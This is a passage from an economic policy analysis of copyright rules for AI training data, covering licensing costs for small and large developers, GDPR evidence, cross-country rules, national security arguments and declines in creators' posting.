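Some costs of a rule hardly depend on a developer's size. Every developer has to read the law, write a copyright policy, check opt-outs and answer complaints. Lawsuits are the most extreme case. ROSS closed because of the cost of one, while Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and continued operating. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) argues that unclear law also raises barriers to entry, because companies with large legal teams cope with it better. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its argument is consistent with the rise in citations by small firms after American courts struck down large firms' patents.

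Licence fees have a similar effect if sellers charge every buyer about the same.

Private data gives large platforms another advantage. Companies that run social networks, video sites and popular chatbots hold data that crawler blocks don't affect. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) names Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta among the platforms that have been changing their terms of service to widen their rights over users' content. Companies can often train on people's conversations with their free chatbots. Restrictions on the open web make this private data more valuable, and start-ups without users don't have any.

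Companies that trained before a rule took effect have a head start, because they keep their old crawls and models. A newcomer can partly catch up by starting from an open model. The Slovenian project GAMS, for example, takes a model trained mostly on English and continues training it on Slovene. If a rule stopped companies from releasing older models, newcomers would lose this option, but the companies could keep using the models themselves.

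### One licensing bill, three developers

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) collects reported prices for training data. OpenAI agreed to pay the newspaper group News Corp at least $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. Google pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year, and OpenAI pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith $16 million. A developer licensing all three sources at these prices would pay at least $126 million a year.

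The large developer in the table has about the revenue that Jia and colleagues report for OpenAI in 2024. The other two are fictitious.

| | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $3.5 billion | $200 million | $20 million |
| Flat bill of $126 million, as a share of revenue | 3.6% | 63% | 630% |
| Payment if the fee is 3.6% of revenue | $126 million | $7.2 million | $0.7 million |

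A flat fee for training data that is a modest expense for a large developer can be more than a small one can afford. A fee set as a share of revenue takes the same proportion from each.

Small developers may struggle to get discounts, even though another copy of an archive costs a publisher almost nothing to supply. The publisher has little reason to spend weeks negotiating a contract worth a few thousand dollars, and it may fear that a small buyer will pass the text on. Small developers also have less to offer besides money. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its software, which a start-up with an unknown product could hardly match.

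### Who signs licensing deals

The public market for training data is growing, and its buyers are mostly large companies. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a newsletter's count, lists 91 public deals by June 2026. There were none in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 28 in 2024. OpenAI had signed 24, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* records that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon signed deals with publishers in the second half of 2025, so the group of buyers has widened, but mainly to other very large companies.

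Prices are mostly secret. Jia and colleagues analysed 73 deals and found no published amount for 57 of them. The published amounts totalled $677.3 million. Some sellers are willing to license to AI companies but are selective about which ones. CJR, a journalism review, reports that the *New York Times* licensed its work to Amazon for $20 million to $25 million a year while it was suing OpenAI.

These counts can't show that small developers never buy data. JC Cangilla, a former dealmaker at Meta, told Media and the Machine that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. A publisher gains much more prestige from announcing a contract with OpenAI than one with a start-up, so small developers' purchases are probably the most likely to be missing.

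Exclusive contracts would be worse for small developers than high prices, because they shut out even developers that can pay. Cooper and colleagues describe the big licensing deals as exclusive and worry that they make content unavailable to others. But Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most licences are non-exclusive, although buyers pay extra for exclusivity. Sellers have good reason to prefer non-exclusive licences, which let them sell the same archive repeatedly. According to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, the picture library Shutterstock reportedly earned more than $100 million from OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Google and Apple. For now, price is probably a bigger obstacle to small developers than exclusivity.

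### Public and open-source developers in Europe

Publicly funded projects in Europe have small budgets and often have to give their models away. Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) interviewed people from several of them for *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building models for the EU's official languages, has no budget for licences or its own crawling, so it relies on existing web collections. Most of its languages needed another 100 billion words each, which it gets by machine-translating English web pages.

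The EU's exception for scientific research does not let rights holders opt out, so it should help publicly funded AI projects. But public funders often want companies to be able to use the finished models, and several teams doubt that the research exception covers this. The Polish project PLLUM and the German project SOOFI relied on the commercial exception instead, which requires them to respect opt-outs. One interviewee said that filtering out sites that state their opt-outs in ordinary prose would use a significant part of the project's computing budget.

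Uncertainty about whether data can legally be shared may cost these teams more than the opt-outs. The HPLT project spent €6 million turning web crawls into 50 terabytes of clean text in 200 languages, and lawyers are unsure whether it may share that text. If ten teams each had to repeat the work, they would spend €60 million instead of €6 million.

The Latvian company Tilde benefited from shared text collections. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a model with 30 billion weights for 34 European languages without crawling the web itself. It used public collections, including earlier versions of HPLT's, and relied on their builders to have checked for opt-outs. Its own compliance work consisted mainly of filtering out blacklisted sites, limiting repetition and documenting its sources, as the EU's AI Act requires. In a small test, professional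 editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in the model's Latvian, compared with almost ten for Google's Gemma 2, a model of similar size. This suggests that a small developer can outperform a large one in a language the large one neglects, provided it has access to the text.

Some projects have licensed text without spending large sums. Publishers in Slovenia gave material to GAMS partly because taking part was good for their image, and the national library agreed to open its digitised collection after two years of talks. The Dutch project GPT-NL negotiated collectively with a group of data providers and promised them a share of its revenue, in proportion to how much of their data it used. Projects that give their models away could not make the same offer, because GPT-NL's revenue comes from charging companies for its model.

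Drabczyk and Tarkowski conducted only eight interviews, none with large companies, which may have the same complaints. Their organisations also campaign for wider access to knowledge. The study is good evidence of the obstacles small teams face, but not of how much larger those obstacles are than the ones large companies face.

### What happened after the EU tightened its privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires firms to protect personal data, keep records of how they use it, and in many cases delete it on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law raised the cost of data for nearly every firm in Europe at once, so economists could measure whether it hurt small firms more than large ones.

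Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, provide the strongest evidence. They studied about 37,000 firms that rented storage and computing from one large cloud provider, and compared firms that used only European data centres with similar firms that used only American ones. The two groups followed similar trends before the GDPR. Two years after it took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and did 15% less computing.

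Demirer and colleagues then estimated how much the law had raised the cost of data. They measured how firms adjust their mix of storage and computing when cloud prices change, and worked out what price rise would have caused the shift they saw in Europe. The average rise was 22%, but it was about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

The true gap between small and large firms is probably wider, because these figures exclude costs that don't grow with the amount of data, such as a data protection officer's salary. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys in which the total cost of compliance ranges from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms to $70 million for large ones. That is about 40 times as much, but the largest firms are far more than 40 times as big as the smallest, which suggests that compliance costs small firms more relative to their size. On the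 other hand, total production costs rose by only 0.6% in software and less elsewhere, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. The study also left out multinationals, which include the biggest technology companies.

Customers can also favour large suppliers when their legal risk rises. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites had cut their use of these vendors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because of Google and Facebook. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the sites, not their visitors, made the choice.

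The increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6% higher. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, and the use of vendors had been growing for years, so the later figures are less reliable than those for the first week. Regulators issued no fines to the industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old habits once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law.

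The GDPR seems to have discouraged investment in young companies too. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports that monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% among companies that depended more on data and 30% among companies up to three years old. ITIF (2025), a think tank, reports a smaller effect from a later study of nearly 100,000 deals, a 13% fall in American investors' venture investment in the EU. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the larger one.

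The most dramatic result is also the most disputed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built. However, the law covers any app with European users, so Janßen and colleagues struggled to find unaffected apps for comparison. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that, without a control group, the study probably overestimates how many apps left because of the law. The survey supports some effect, though the share of developers who withdrew an app is much smaller than the share of apps that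 disappeared.

### Why privacy law is an imperfect guide to copyright

The GDPR applies to businesses of all kinds, including restaurants and hairdressers, whereas few organisations train large models from scratch, and those that do already spend heavily on computing. A legal bill that would ruin an app developer might be a small part of their budget. This suggests that the GDPR results exaggerate the effect of paperwork on these organisations. The results are a better guide to the effect on small teams that fine-tune models or build specialist datasets.

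Payment is the main difference that would make a licence rule harder on small developers than privacy law. Firms that comply with privacy law pay lawyers, engineers and security staff, but they rarely pay the people whose data they hold. A licence rule would add fees to the same compliance work, and the flat fee in the worked example is a far greater burden on small developers than any Demirer and colleagues measured.

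The source of the data also differs. Most firms collect personal data from their own customers and can ask them for consent, whereas AI developers mostly want text by strangers, whom they may not be able to find. A small company can comply with the GDPR by collecting less, but an AI developer that collects too little gets a worse product.

Of the GDPR results, the website owners' behaviour is the most likely to apply to AI. A hospital or bank that fears a copyright claim over its chatbot would probably prefer a supplier that could afford the damages. Small developers could then lose customers even if no rightsholder sued them.

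### The case that restrictions would hurt large developers more

Rightsholders prefer to sue companies that can pay. This is probably why sampling fell most among the most prominent hip-hop artists. European privacy regulators have also imposed their largest fines on the biggest companies, including €1.2 billion for Meta and €746 million for Amazon, while a quarter of the published fines were below €2,000. If enforcement of training data restrictions also focuses on large companies, a small developer might train on restricted text for years without anybody noticing.

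But obscurity protects a developer only while it stays small. Investors and business customers will ask about its training data long before it is large enough to challenge OpenAI, much as record labels asked independent artists about samples. ROSS's rival also noticed it early because the two competed directly. Obscurity therefore protects hobbyists and researchers better than it protects start-ups that want to take customers from an established company.

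A second argument is that loose rules favour whoever has the most computing power. When everybody can train on the same text, the company with the most chips can get the most from it. A small firm with a valuable archive also can't stop a richer one from training on it. Under a licence rule, the small firm could charge for access or keep the archive for its own model. The Bell patents offer some support for this argument, since free access to them helped newcomers little in telecommunications, where Bell still controlled the market.

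But even if free use creates few new rivals, restrictions wouldn't necessarily help small developers. Developers would pay licence fees on top of the cost of chips, and those with the most chips are best able to replace lost text by training larger models. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern with the GDPR, which raised the cost of data by 29% for the firms that relied least on computing and by 19% for those that relied on it most. A licence rule would help small firms that own good data, but most small developers would need to buy data from others.

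### Which rules favour whom

These forecasts compare each rule with free use. They are inferences from the licence prices, the European projects and the GDPR studies, because nobody has measured how such rules affect competition between AI developers.

| Rule | Position of small developers relative to large ones | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fair use decided case by case | Worse | Small developers can't afford a long lawsuit, even one they would win |
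| Opt-out with many different signals | Somewhat worse | Checking is expensive, and refused text goes to those who can pay |
| Opt-out with one standard signal and shared datasets | About the same | One team can filter the text for everybody |
| Separate licence for each source | Much worse | Flat fees and negotiating costs |
| Statutory or collective licence with a flat fee | Worse | The fee is a larger share of a small developer's revenue |
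| Statutory or collective licence with a fee based on revenue | About the same, or better if small developers are exempt | The fee grows with the developer |

The forecast for separate licences is the most certain because the reported prices and the GDPR studies both support it. The fair use forecast is the least certain because it depends on whether rightsholders sue small companies.

Extending a rule to existing models might not remove established companies' head start, because large companies could retrain or settle, while many small developers would lose the open models they build on.

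Fees based on revenue would also be harder to calculate for large companies. A start-up that sells only a chatbot has an obvious revenue figure, but Google and Microsoft build AI into search engines and office software, so a public authority would have to decide how much of the income from those products comes from the model. If it counted only direct sales of AI, the largest companies could pay less than the start-up for the same text.

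## Would AI development move to countries with looser rules?

A developer that dislikes one country's rule on training data can train its models in another. Each country's copyright law covers copying inside its own borders, and a developer can send text to a foreign data centre in hours. If a country required licences for training, developers would probably move many training runs abroad. They would be less likely to move their whole companies, and a developer that trains abroad may still face legal trouble when it sells the model at home.

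### The rules in six countries

| Country | Commercial training on protected works in late 2026 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed without payment | Exception in force since 2019 |
| Singapore | Allowed without payment | Exception passed in 2021 |
| China | Unclear | AI service rules of 2023 tell providers to respect intellectual property |
| United Kingdom | No exception | Government dropped its opt-out plan in March 2026 |
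| Australia | No exception | Government refused one in 2025, but an opt-out plan leaked in October 2026 |
| India | Unsettled | Government committee proposed a statutory licence in December 2025 |

Japan amended its copyright act in 2018 to allow uses of a work that are not for enjoying its expression, unless they would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. *Confronting the AI Copyright Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that Japan hopes to become "the world's most AI-friendly country" and that Singapore's similar exception covers "computational data analysis". Neither law gives rightsholders an opt-out like the EU's.

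British law lets people mine text without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed copying the EU's opt-out, which musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John opposed. The government has since abandoned it as its preferred option. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026), it will collect more evidence before proposing anything else. A House of Lords committee had just urged a "licensing-first" approach (DLA Piper, 2026). There has been little progress since. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister to ask who in government was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). British publishers say the law already forbids unlicensed training, so no reform is needed. Jo Twist, who heads the music industry's trade body, told Computer Weekly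 that she did not want any exception "further down the line" either.

Australia may be about to change direction. Its government ruled out an exception in October 2025, but a year later IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) described a leaked plan for an exemption with an opt-out. India's committee proposed letting developers train on any lawfully accessed work in return for royalties based on their revenue.

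China's position is the hardest to classify. In 2011 its Supreme People's Court issued a policy document that let courts excuse some copying needed for technical innovation, provided it did not unreasonably harm the author. The 2023 rules for public AI services are more restrictive, at least as written. How strictly the authorities apply them to training matters more than their wording.

### What the cross-country studies found

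If loose rules attract research and investment, countries with looser rules should have more of both. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2021), in *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research*, tested this on academic data mining. They classified 42 large economies by whether researchers needed the rightsholder's consent for data mining, and counted journal articles on data mining from the early 1990s to 2014. These articles made up a significantly smaller share of all research in countries where researchers needed consent.

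An earlier version, *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?* (2015), gives the details.

| Could academics mine without consent? | Country-years | Data mining articles per 1,000 research articles |
|---|---|---|
| No | 528 | 0.54 |
| Probably not | 162 | 0.67 |
| Probably | 71 | 1.64 |
| Yes | 6 | 0.60 |

After adjusting for income, population, the rule of law and total research output, Handke and colleagues still found about 1.5 more articles per thousand in the "probably" group than in the "no" group. The last row, which seems to contradict this, covers only Japan from 2010 and Britain in 2014, too soon after their reforms to judge their effect.

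Timing may explain part of the gap. Data mining research was growing quickly everywhere, and Taiwan, Israel, South Korea, Canada and China joined the "probably" group between 2003 and 2012. The 2015 regressions did not adjust for the year, so some of the worldwide growth would have counted as an effect of looser law. The 2021 article used quasi-experimental designs, which suit this problem better, and reached the same conclusion. Israel and South Korea are the most useful cases because they adopted fair use after trade agreements with the United States, so a boom in data mining is less likely to have prompted the reform. But two countries are too few to settle the question.

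Handke and colleagues also found less data mining research in restrictive countries where people obey the law more, and took this as a sign that copyright was responsible, but the 2015 figures behind this finding give that theory little support. A one-point improvement on a rule-of-law index went with 0.64 fewer data mining articles per thousand in countries that required consent, and 0.60 fewer in countries that probably did not. If copyright were the reason, the link should have been much weaker in the second group. The second figure is imprecise, so the similarity doesn't refute the theory.

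The 0.5% growth gap between countries with and without mining exceptions comes from studies of AI itself. In *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, Peukert measured AI publications, open-source projects, patent filings and new companies. In his summary for CEPA, he reports that permissive countries produced 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures each month than restrictive ones, after he controlled for income, population and research spending. These are differences in level, while the 0.5% is a difference in growth. A gap of 0.5% a month would take about five years to add up to 38%, while a gap of 0.5% a year would take 65 years, so the growth figure is probably monthly.

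Peukert's controls leave out much of what makes the United States strong in AI, including its venture capital, cloud companies and universities. Causation could also run the other way, because a country with many AI companies has more people lobbying for an exception.

Another problem is that Peukert put Britain in the most permissive group with the United States and Japan, although Britain's copyright exception excludes commercial training and British technology companies say the law holds them back. Britain has many AI companies, so moving it to a stricter group would probably narrow the gap between the groups. Neither research programme can therefore show how many developers would move if one country tightened its rules. They do suggest that strict copyright is unlikely to help a country's AI research. Academics who need only a library's database are probably more sensitive to a consent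 rule than a company that can train abroad.

### What else decides where developers train

Copyright is only one of a developer's costs. Peukert cites an analysis of four large models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, in which chips and other hardware made up 47% to 65% of the development cost, staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. The analysis did not include any cost for access to data.

The table assumes a model that costs $1 billion to develop. The same analysts project that the most expensive models could pass that level by 2027. The table also uses those shares and the licence prices from the previous section, where three large publishers' archives together cost $126 million a year.

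| Change | Extra cost | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs three times as much | $40–120 million | 4–12% |
| Developer must license three large archives | $126 million | 13% |
| Staff cost 20% more | $58–98 million | 6–10% |

The electricity, staff and licence figures are each large enough to influence where a company trains, but none is clearly decisive. For a $100 million model, the electricity and staff figures shrink in proportion but the licence bill does not, so copyright gives smaller developers a stronger reason to move than larger ones. Separate licences for the open web would cost far more than licences for three archives.

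Moving a training run is easier than moving a company. Engineers in London can avoid British restrictions on training data by renting chips in Texas, provided the copying involved in collecting and preparing the data also happens outside Britain. Britain then loses the data centre and its jobs but may keep the researchers, the investors and the headquarters.

Britain seems to fit this description. The British think tank Onward, which wants a Japanese-style copyright exception, says in *Permission to Learn* that no leading language model is trained in Britain and that Stability AI, a London company that makes image generators, does all its training abroad. Onward blames copyright, which it calls perhaps "the gravest present danger" to British AI. But it also reports that British industry pays the highest electricity prices in the developed world and that planning rules delay data centres.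 Either could also explain why companies train abroad. Onward's figures show that 116 British AI companies received their first funding in 2024, the second-highest number of any country, so a restrictive law has not stopped people from founding them.

Japan's copyright exception has been in force since 2019, yet the strongest public models come from American companies that train mainly in the United States. This shows that an exception is not enough to create a leading industry. We can't infer from it how many existing developers would move to escape a strict rule, because American developers have trained on the assumption that fair use protects them, so Japan offered them little they didn't already have. If an American appeals court rejected fair use for generative models, Japan and Singapore would offer them a legal advantage.

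### Whether moving escapes the rule

The photo agency Getty Images tested how much protection foreign training gives a developer when it sued Stability AI in London. Getty said Stability had used millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped the claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It still argued that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the model's weights do not store the photographs. Getty appealed, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes the case as it went before the Court of Appeal in 2026.

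A week after the London judgment, a court in Munich reached nearly the opposite conclusion about whether a model contains copies of its training data. GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that this amounted to copying them, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover it. The judgment was open to appeal.

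The two courts considered different facts. The German judges knew that users could get the lyrics out of the model with simple requests, while few people can get a particular photograph out of Stable Diffusion. But their disagreement over whether a model contains copies matters to a developer deciding where to train. If it contains none, a company can train in a permissive country and sell everywhere. Otherwise, anyone who hosts or distributes the model may be copying the works again wherever they do so, and training in Singapore would not help. In that case, the developer would do better to stop its model memorising whole works.

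The High Court's view also matters to developers who don't train models from scratch. A small British team can take an open model from abroad and fine-tune it on its own data, as the Slovenian project GAMS did. If the Court of Appeal decided that model weights could be an infringing copy, that team would face the legal risk that the original developer had avoided by training elsewhere.

Under Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe should respect the EU opt-out wherever they train them, so that nobody gains an advantage from weaker rules abroad. Recitals explain a law's purpose but aren't binding as its articles are, though *All AIs on the EU* (2025) notes that they can still matter when an article's wording is ambiguous. A court could therefore apply the duty to a model trained in Virginia, or decide that the training there didn't break European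 copyright law and that the developer had no duty to respect the opt-out.

Onward objects to rules of this kind because the Berne Convention leaves each country to govern copying within its own territory. This is a good argument against applying British copyright to copies made in Texas, but a weaker one against setting conditions on products sold in Britain. Countries regularly refuse goods that don't meet their standards, even if they were made legally abroad. The GDPR similarly applies to foreign companies that serve people in Europe.

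A rule on selling a model removes most of the benefit of training it abroad, but a developer can still withdraw from the market. Onward warns that Britain could lose access to leading models if its rules were uniquely burdensome. The threat of withdrawal is more credible when the market is small or compliance is expensive. A company would give up far more by leaving the EU than by leaving Britain or Australia, so a small country that acts alone has less power to impose such a rule. Indian-style royalties on revenue could also reach companies that train abroad, but only if those companies want access to the market enough to pay.

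Even developers that stay might leave out the works that a rule protects. Peukert thinks that European works could become underused if foreign companies train on whatever is easiest to obtain. Demand for models that know Slovak law or Danish novels gives companies a commercial reason to include such works, but the reason is weaker for small languages. A strict rule in one country could then leave the location of AI development unchanged and mainly make foreign models worse in that country's language. Companies also have commercial reasons to comply, and the law firm RPC advises large platforms to assume that products for British users will need to respect copyright.

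### Would strict rules hand the lead to China?

American officials worry more about losing the lead in AI than about losing data centres. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief backing OpenAI in the lawsuits brought by the *New York Times* and others. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), this is apparently the government's first intervention in these cases. The brief is advisory, and the judge may ignore it.

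The US Department of Justice argues in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) that AI matters for intelligence analysis, weapons and the wider economy, so rules that make it much harder to develop in America would "give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered". The passage on national security does not name these adversaries. The department also says that licence fees would put American companies behind competitors in countries that don't consistently respect American intellectual property. It takes no position on whether licensing is feasible, and claims only that licensing would "at least hamper innovation".

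Others had been making the argument for some time before the government adopted it. In March 2025, OpenAI linked freedom to train with competition from China in a submission to the White House. That July, the law professor Edward Lee (2025) told a Senate committee that courts and legislators should weigh the national interest in AI, and pointed out that China had also made AI a priority.

Alan Shimel, who runs a technology media company, gives a publisher's reply in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (2026). He says no AI company has ever paid his company for training, and argues that if the country needs privately funded work for a strategic project, "the United States can pay the invoice". He adds that competition with China is not among the four fair use factors. That is true of the statute, but as the Justice Department notes, the Supreme Court has allowed judges to consider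 the public benefits of copying under the fourth factor, so a court could give some weight to competition with China.

Shimel's best point is about the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would help American companies stop foreign rivals from extracting their models' abilities by collecting the models' answers. "Apparently, intellectual property becomes strategically important after it enters the model," he writes. The bill also weakens the Justice Department's case in a way he does not mention. If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, as the bill's supporters fear, a rule that slowed the development of American models would also slow that of Chinese ones, though probably by less.

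The Justice Department does not estimate how far a licence rule would set American developers back. Its evidence of AI's importance to security is a government watchdog's warning about failing to adopt the technology, which is a different problem from failing to train on newspapers. The Chinchilla scaling law implies a delay of about two days if developers respected every opt-out, and about ten weeks if they lost half of all tokens.

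Those delays matter more if the American lead is small. Chinese companies now release the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, and the best American models are some months ahead of them. A ten-week delay would be a large part of that lead, but a two-day delay would be trivial. The national security argument therefore has some force against requiring a separate licence for every work, which could remove far more than half of the text, but almost none against an opt-out.

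Chinese developers of open-weight models caught up during years when American companies also trained mostly without licences, so their success does not show that copyright gave China an advantage. They also release their weights for commercial reasons, such as winning users abroad who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese service. But their progress suggests that a licence rule in one country would not reduce the supply of models trained on unlicensed text. Unless courts treated the weights as infringing copies, American and European companies could download such a model and build on it, and the rightsholders the rule was meant to protect would receive nothing from its developer.

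## Would paying creators keep new training data coming?

Rightsholders argue for restriction by saying that unpaid use will reduce the supply of new works in the long run, and this argument applies wherever developers train their models. On several image sites, artists and photographers posted less after AI arrived, often by about a fifth. None of the studies tested whether paying them would reverse the decline.

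### Existing works and new ones

Peukert argues that copyright policy for AI should aim to keep new works coming rather than to compensate people for old ones, because payment can't add to the stock of existing works. The two goals overlap a little, since an author may live on the royalties from one book while writing the next.

How soon a smaller flow of new works would matter depends on how quickly old works lose their value. Peukert assumes that the text used to train language models loses 1.5% of its value a month, partly because models trained on data up to 2019 were still useful for general tasks in 2025. If people produced only 80% of the works needed to replace that loss, the useful stock would be about 3% smaller after one year and 12% smaller after five, and it would never shrink by more than 20%. The effect is therefore small enough to leave out of a forecast for 2027 but not one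 for the 2030s.

### Did artists post less?

The best evidence on the effect of training itself comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. Unsplash released some of these pictures for AI research, including commercial research. Peukert and four colleagues compared the photographers whose pictures were released with other photographers on the site. Both groups faced the same competition from AI images, so the difference mainly reflects the use of their work for training. After August 2022, when AI image generators became widely available, the photographers whose pictures were released uploaded about 21% fewer pictures than the others. Their new pictures were also less novel and less varied.

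These photographers had never charged for downloads, so lost licence fees can't explain why they cut back. They may have resented the use of their work, or feared that AI would cost them the commissions that free pictures help to attract.

Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied DeviantArt, one of the largest art sites. In November 2022 DeviantArt launched DreamUp, an image generator, and by default allowed it to train on everything on the site. Lin compared digital artists who didn't use AI with people who make jewellery, dolls and woodwork by hand, who face little threat from image generators. The digital artists' monthly posts fell by 21% relative to the craftspeople's.

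This figure combines two effects, because DeviantArt introduced a cheap competitor and the training policy on the same day. Lin gives a reason to think the policy mattered. Two other image generators, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, had been available for months, but most DeviantArt artists objected only when they learned that their own work was in the training data. The site reversed the default after two days, but artists kept protesting.

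Lin also followed 1,467 artists who posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram. The digital artists among them didn't cut back on Instagram, so they were probably making as much art as before and withholding some of it from DeviantArt. The works they withheld were no better or worse than the rest. A developer that collects images from open sites still loses those works, but Instagram's owner, Meta, may not. The sample included only artists who stayed active, so it probably misses many who closed their accounts in protest.

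Huang, Fu and Ghose studied two Chinese art sites. According to Lin, their 2023 draft found that artists posted 40% to 50% fewer works after Lofter, one of the sites, launched an image generator, and that the fall persisted after Lofter removed it. Competition from the generator can't explain why the fall continued after its removal, so the artists had probably lost trust in the site. The other site, Graffiti Kingdom, banned AI art. Fu (2026) reports in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* that activity there increased, at least in the short term.

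Two other studies measure competition from AI images, not objections to training. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used data from a stock image marketplace. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, explains that in December 2022 the marketplace began to let artists sell AI images if they labelled them, except in certain categories. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare categories with and without AI images. Peukert reports that the number of images made without AI fell by about 20%, while the total variety, quality and sales of images rose. Buyers were better off, but artists who didn't use AI were worse off.

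In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim and Jin found a similar pattern on Pixiv, a site for manga-style art. Illustrators uploaded significantly less after the launch of a well-known image generator. Comic artists, who need characters to look the same from one panel to the next, were less affected. Illustrators who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut back most.

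| Site | What changed | Fall in human work | What the fall measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplash | Release of photographs for AI training | About 21% | Mostly training |
| DeviantArt | Image generator, trained on users' work by default | 21% | Training and competition |
| Lofter | Image generator | 40–50% in the 2023 draft | Probably loss of trust, and competition |
| Stock image marketplace | AI images allowed on sale | About 20% | Competition |
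| Pixiv | Launch of an image generator elsewhere | Significant | Competition |

Peukert says the studies of Unsplash, DeviantArt, Lofter and the stock marketplace all find similar effects, but the Lofter figure is about twice the others. Lin also quotes an earlier draft of the Unsplash study that put the fall at 40%. A fall of a fifth is therefore near the bottom of the range.

Paying creators for training data mainly addresses the use of their work in training, not competition from AI output. If a customer buys an AI picture instead of a photograph, the photographer loses that sale whether or not the developer paid for its training data. *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, suggests that copyright protection could also reduce competition by making AI images more expensive to produce. That seems unlikely to help much at current prices,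 because a prompt on DreamUp costs less than 10 cents on average. Even a fee that doubled the price would leave it far cheaper than hiring an illustrator.

### Sites that answer questions

Programmers answer each other's questions on Stack Overflow, and their answers are valuable training data for models that write code. Peukert cites four studies that found activity on such sites fell markedly after the release of ChatGPT. If people ask a chatbot instead of a forum, future models will have fewer human answers to learn from.

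The shift from posting questions online to asking chatbots threatens the flow of new data more than artists' protests do, but it is a weaker argument for paying creators. Most people post a question because they need an answer, and a royalty wouldn't persuade them to wait for a stranger's reply when a chatbot replies at once. A developer could pay experts directly to write answers, which Peukert mentions as a source of new data, and that wouldn't require a new copyright rule.

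The evidence on news is mixed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that HuffPost, Business Insider and the *Washington Post* had lost half or more of their visits from search engines in three years. But Peukert describes an early study he co-wrote that compared American and European news sites after Google began showing AI summaries in the United States but not yet in the EU. Total traffic to the American sites held steady. Sites can lose search visitors and gain others, and an average can stay steady even when small outlets lose much of their traffic.

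### Peukert's model, step by step

Peukert's model compares the four kinds of rule by total welfare, meaning the gains to users, AI companies and creators minus the costs of creating works and running the system. The value of an AI service is

A = σ^γ × D_S × μ^m

A is the most that any user would pay. D_S is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of it that developers may train on. The exponent γ determines how much the value falls when part of the stock is missing. If γ is above 1, losing 1% of the works lowers the value by more than 1%. μ is the number of new works divided by the number needed to keep the stock fresh, up to a maximum of 1, and m determines how much freshness matters.

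Suppose a collection of 1,000 works needs 100 new ones a year to stay fresh, but unpaid creators make only 80. Let γ be 2 and m be 0.5. These numbers and the shares of works in the table are illustrative.

| Rule | Share of works available (σ) | Freshness (μ) | Value (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 1 | 0.8 | 894 |
| Opt-out, if owners withdraw 5% of works | 0.95 | 0.8 | 807 |
| Separate licences, if developers clear 70% of works | 0.7 | 1 | 490 |
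| Statutory licence | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Separate licences would beat free use in this example only if developers cleared more than about 95% of works.

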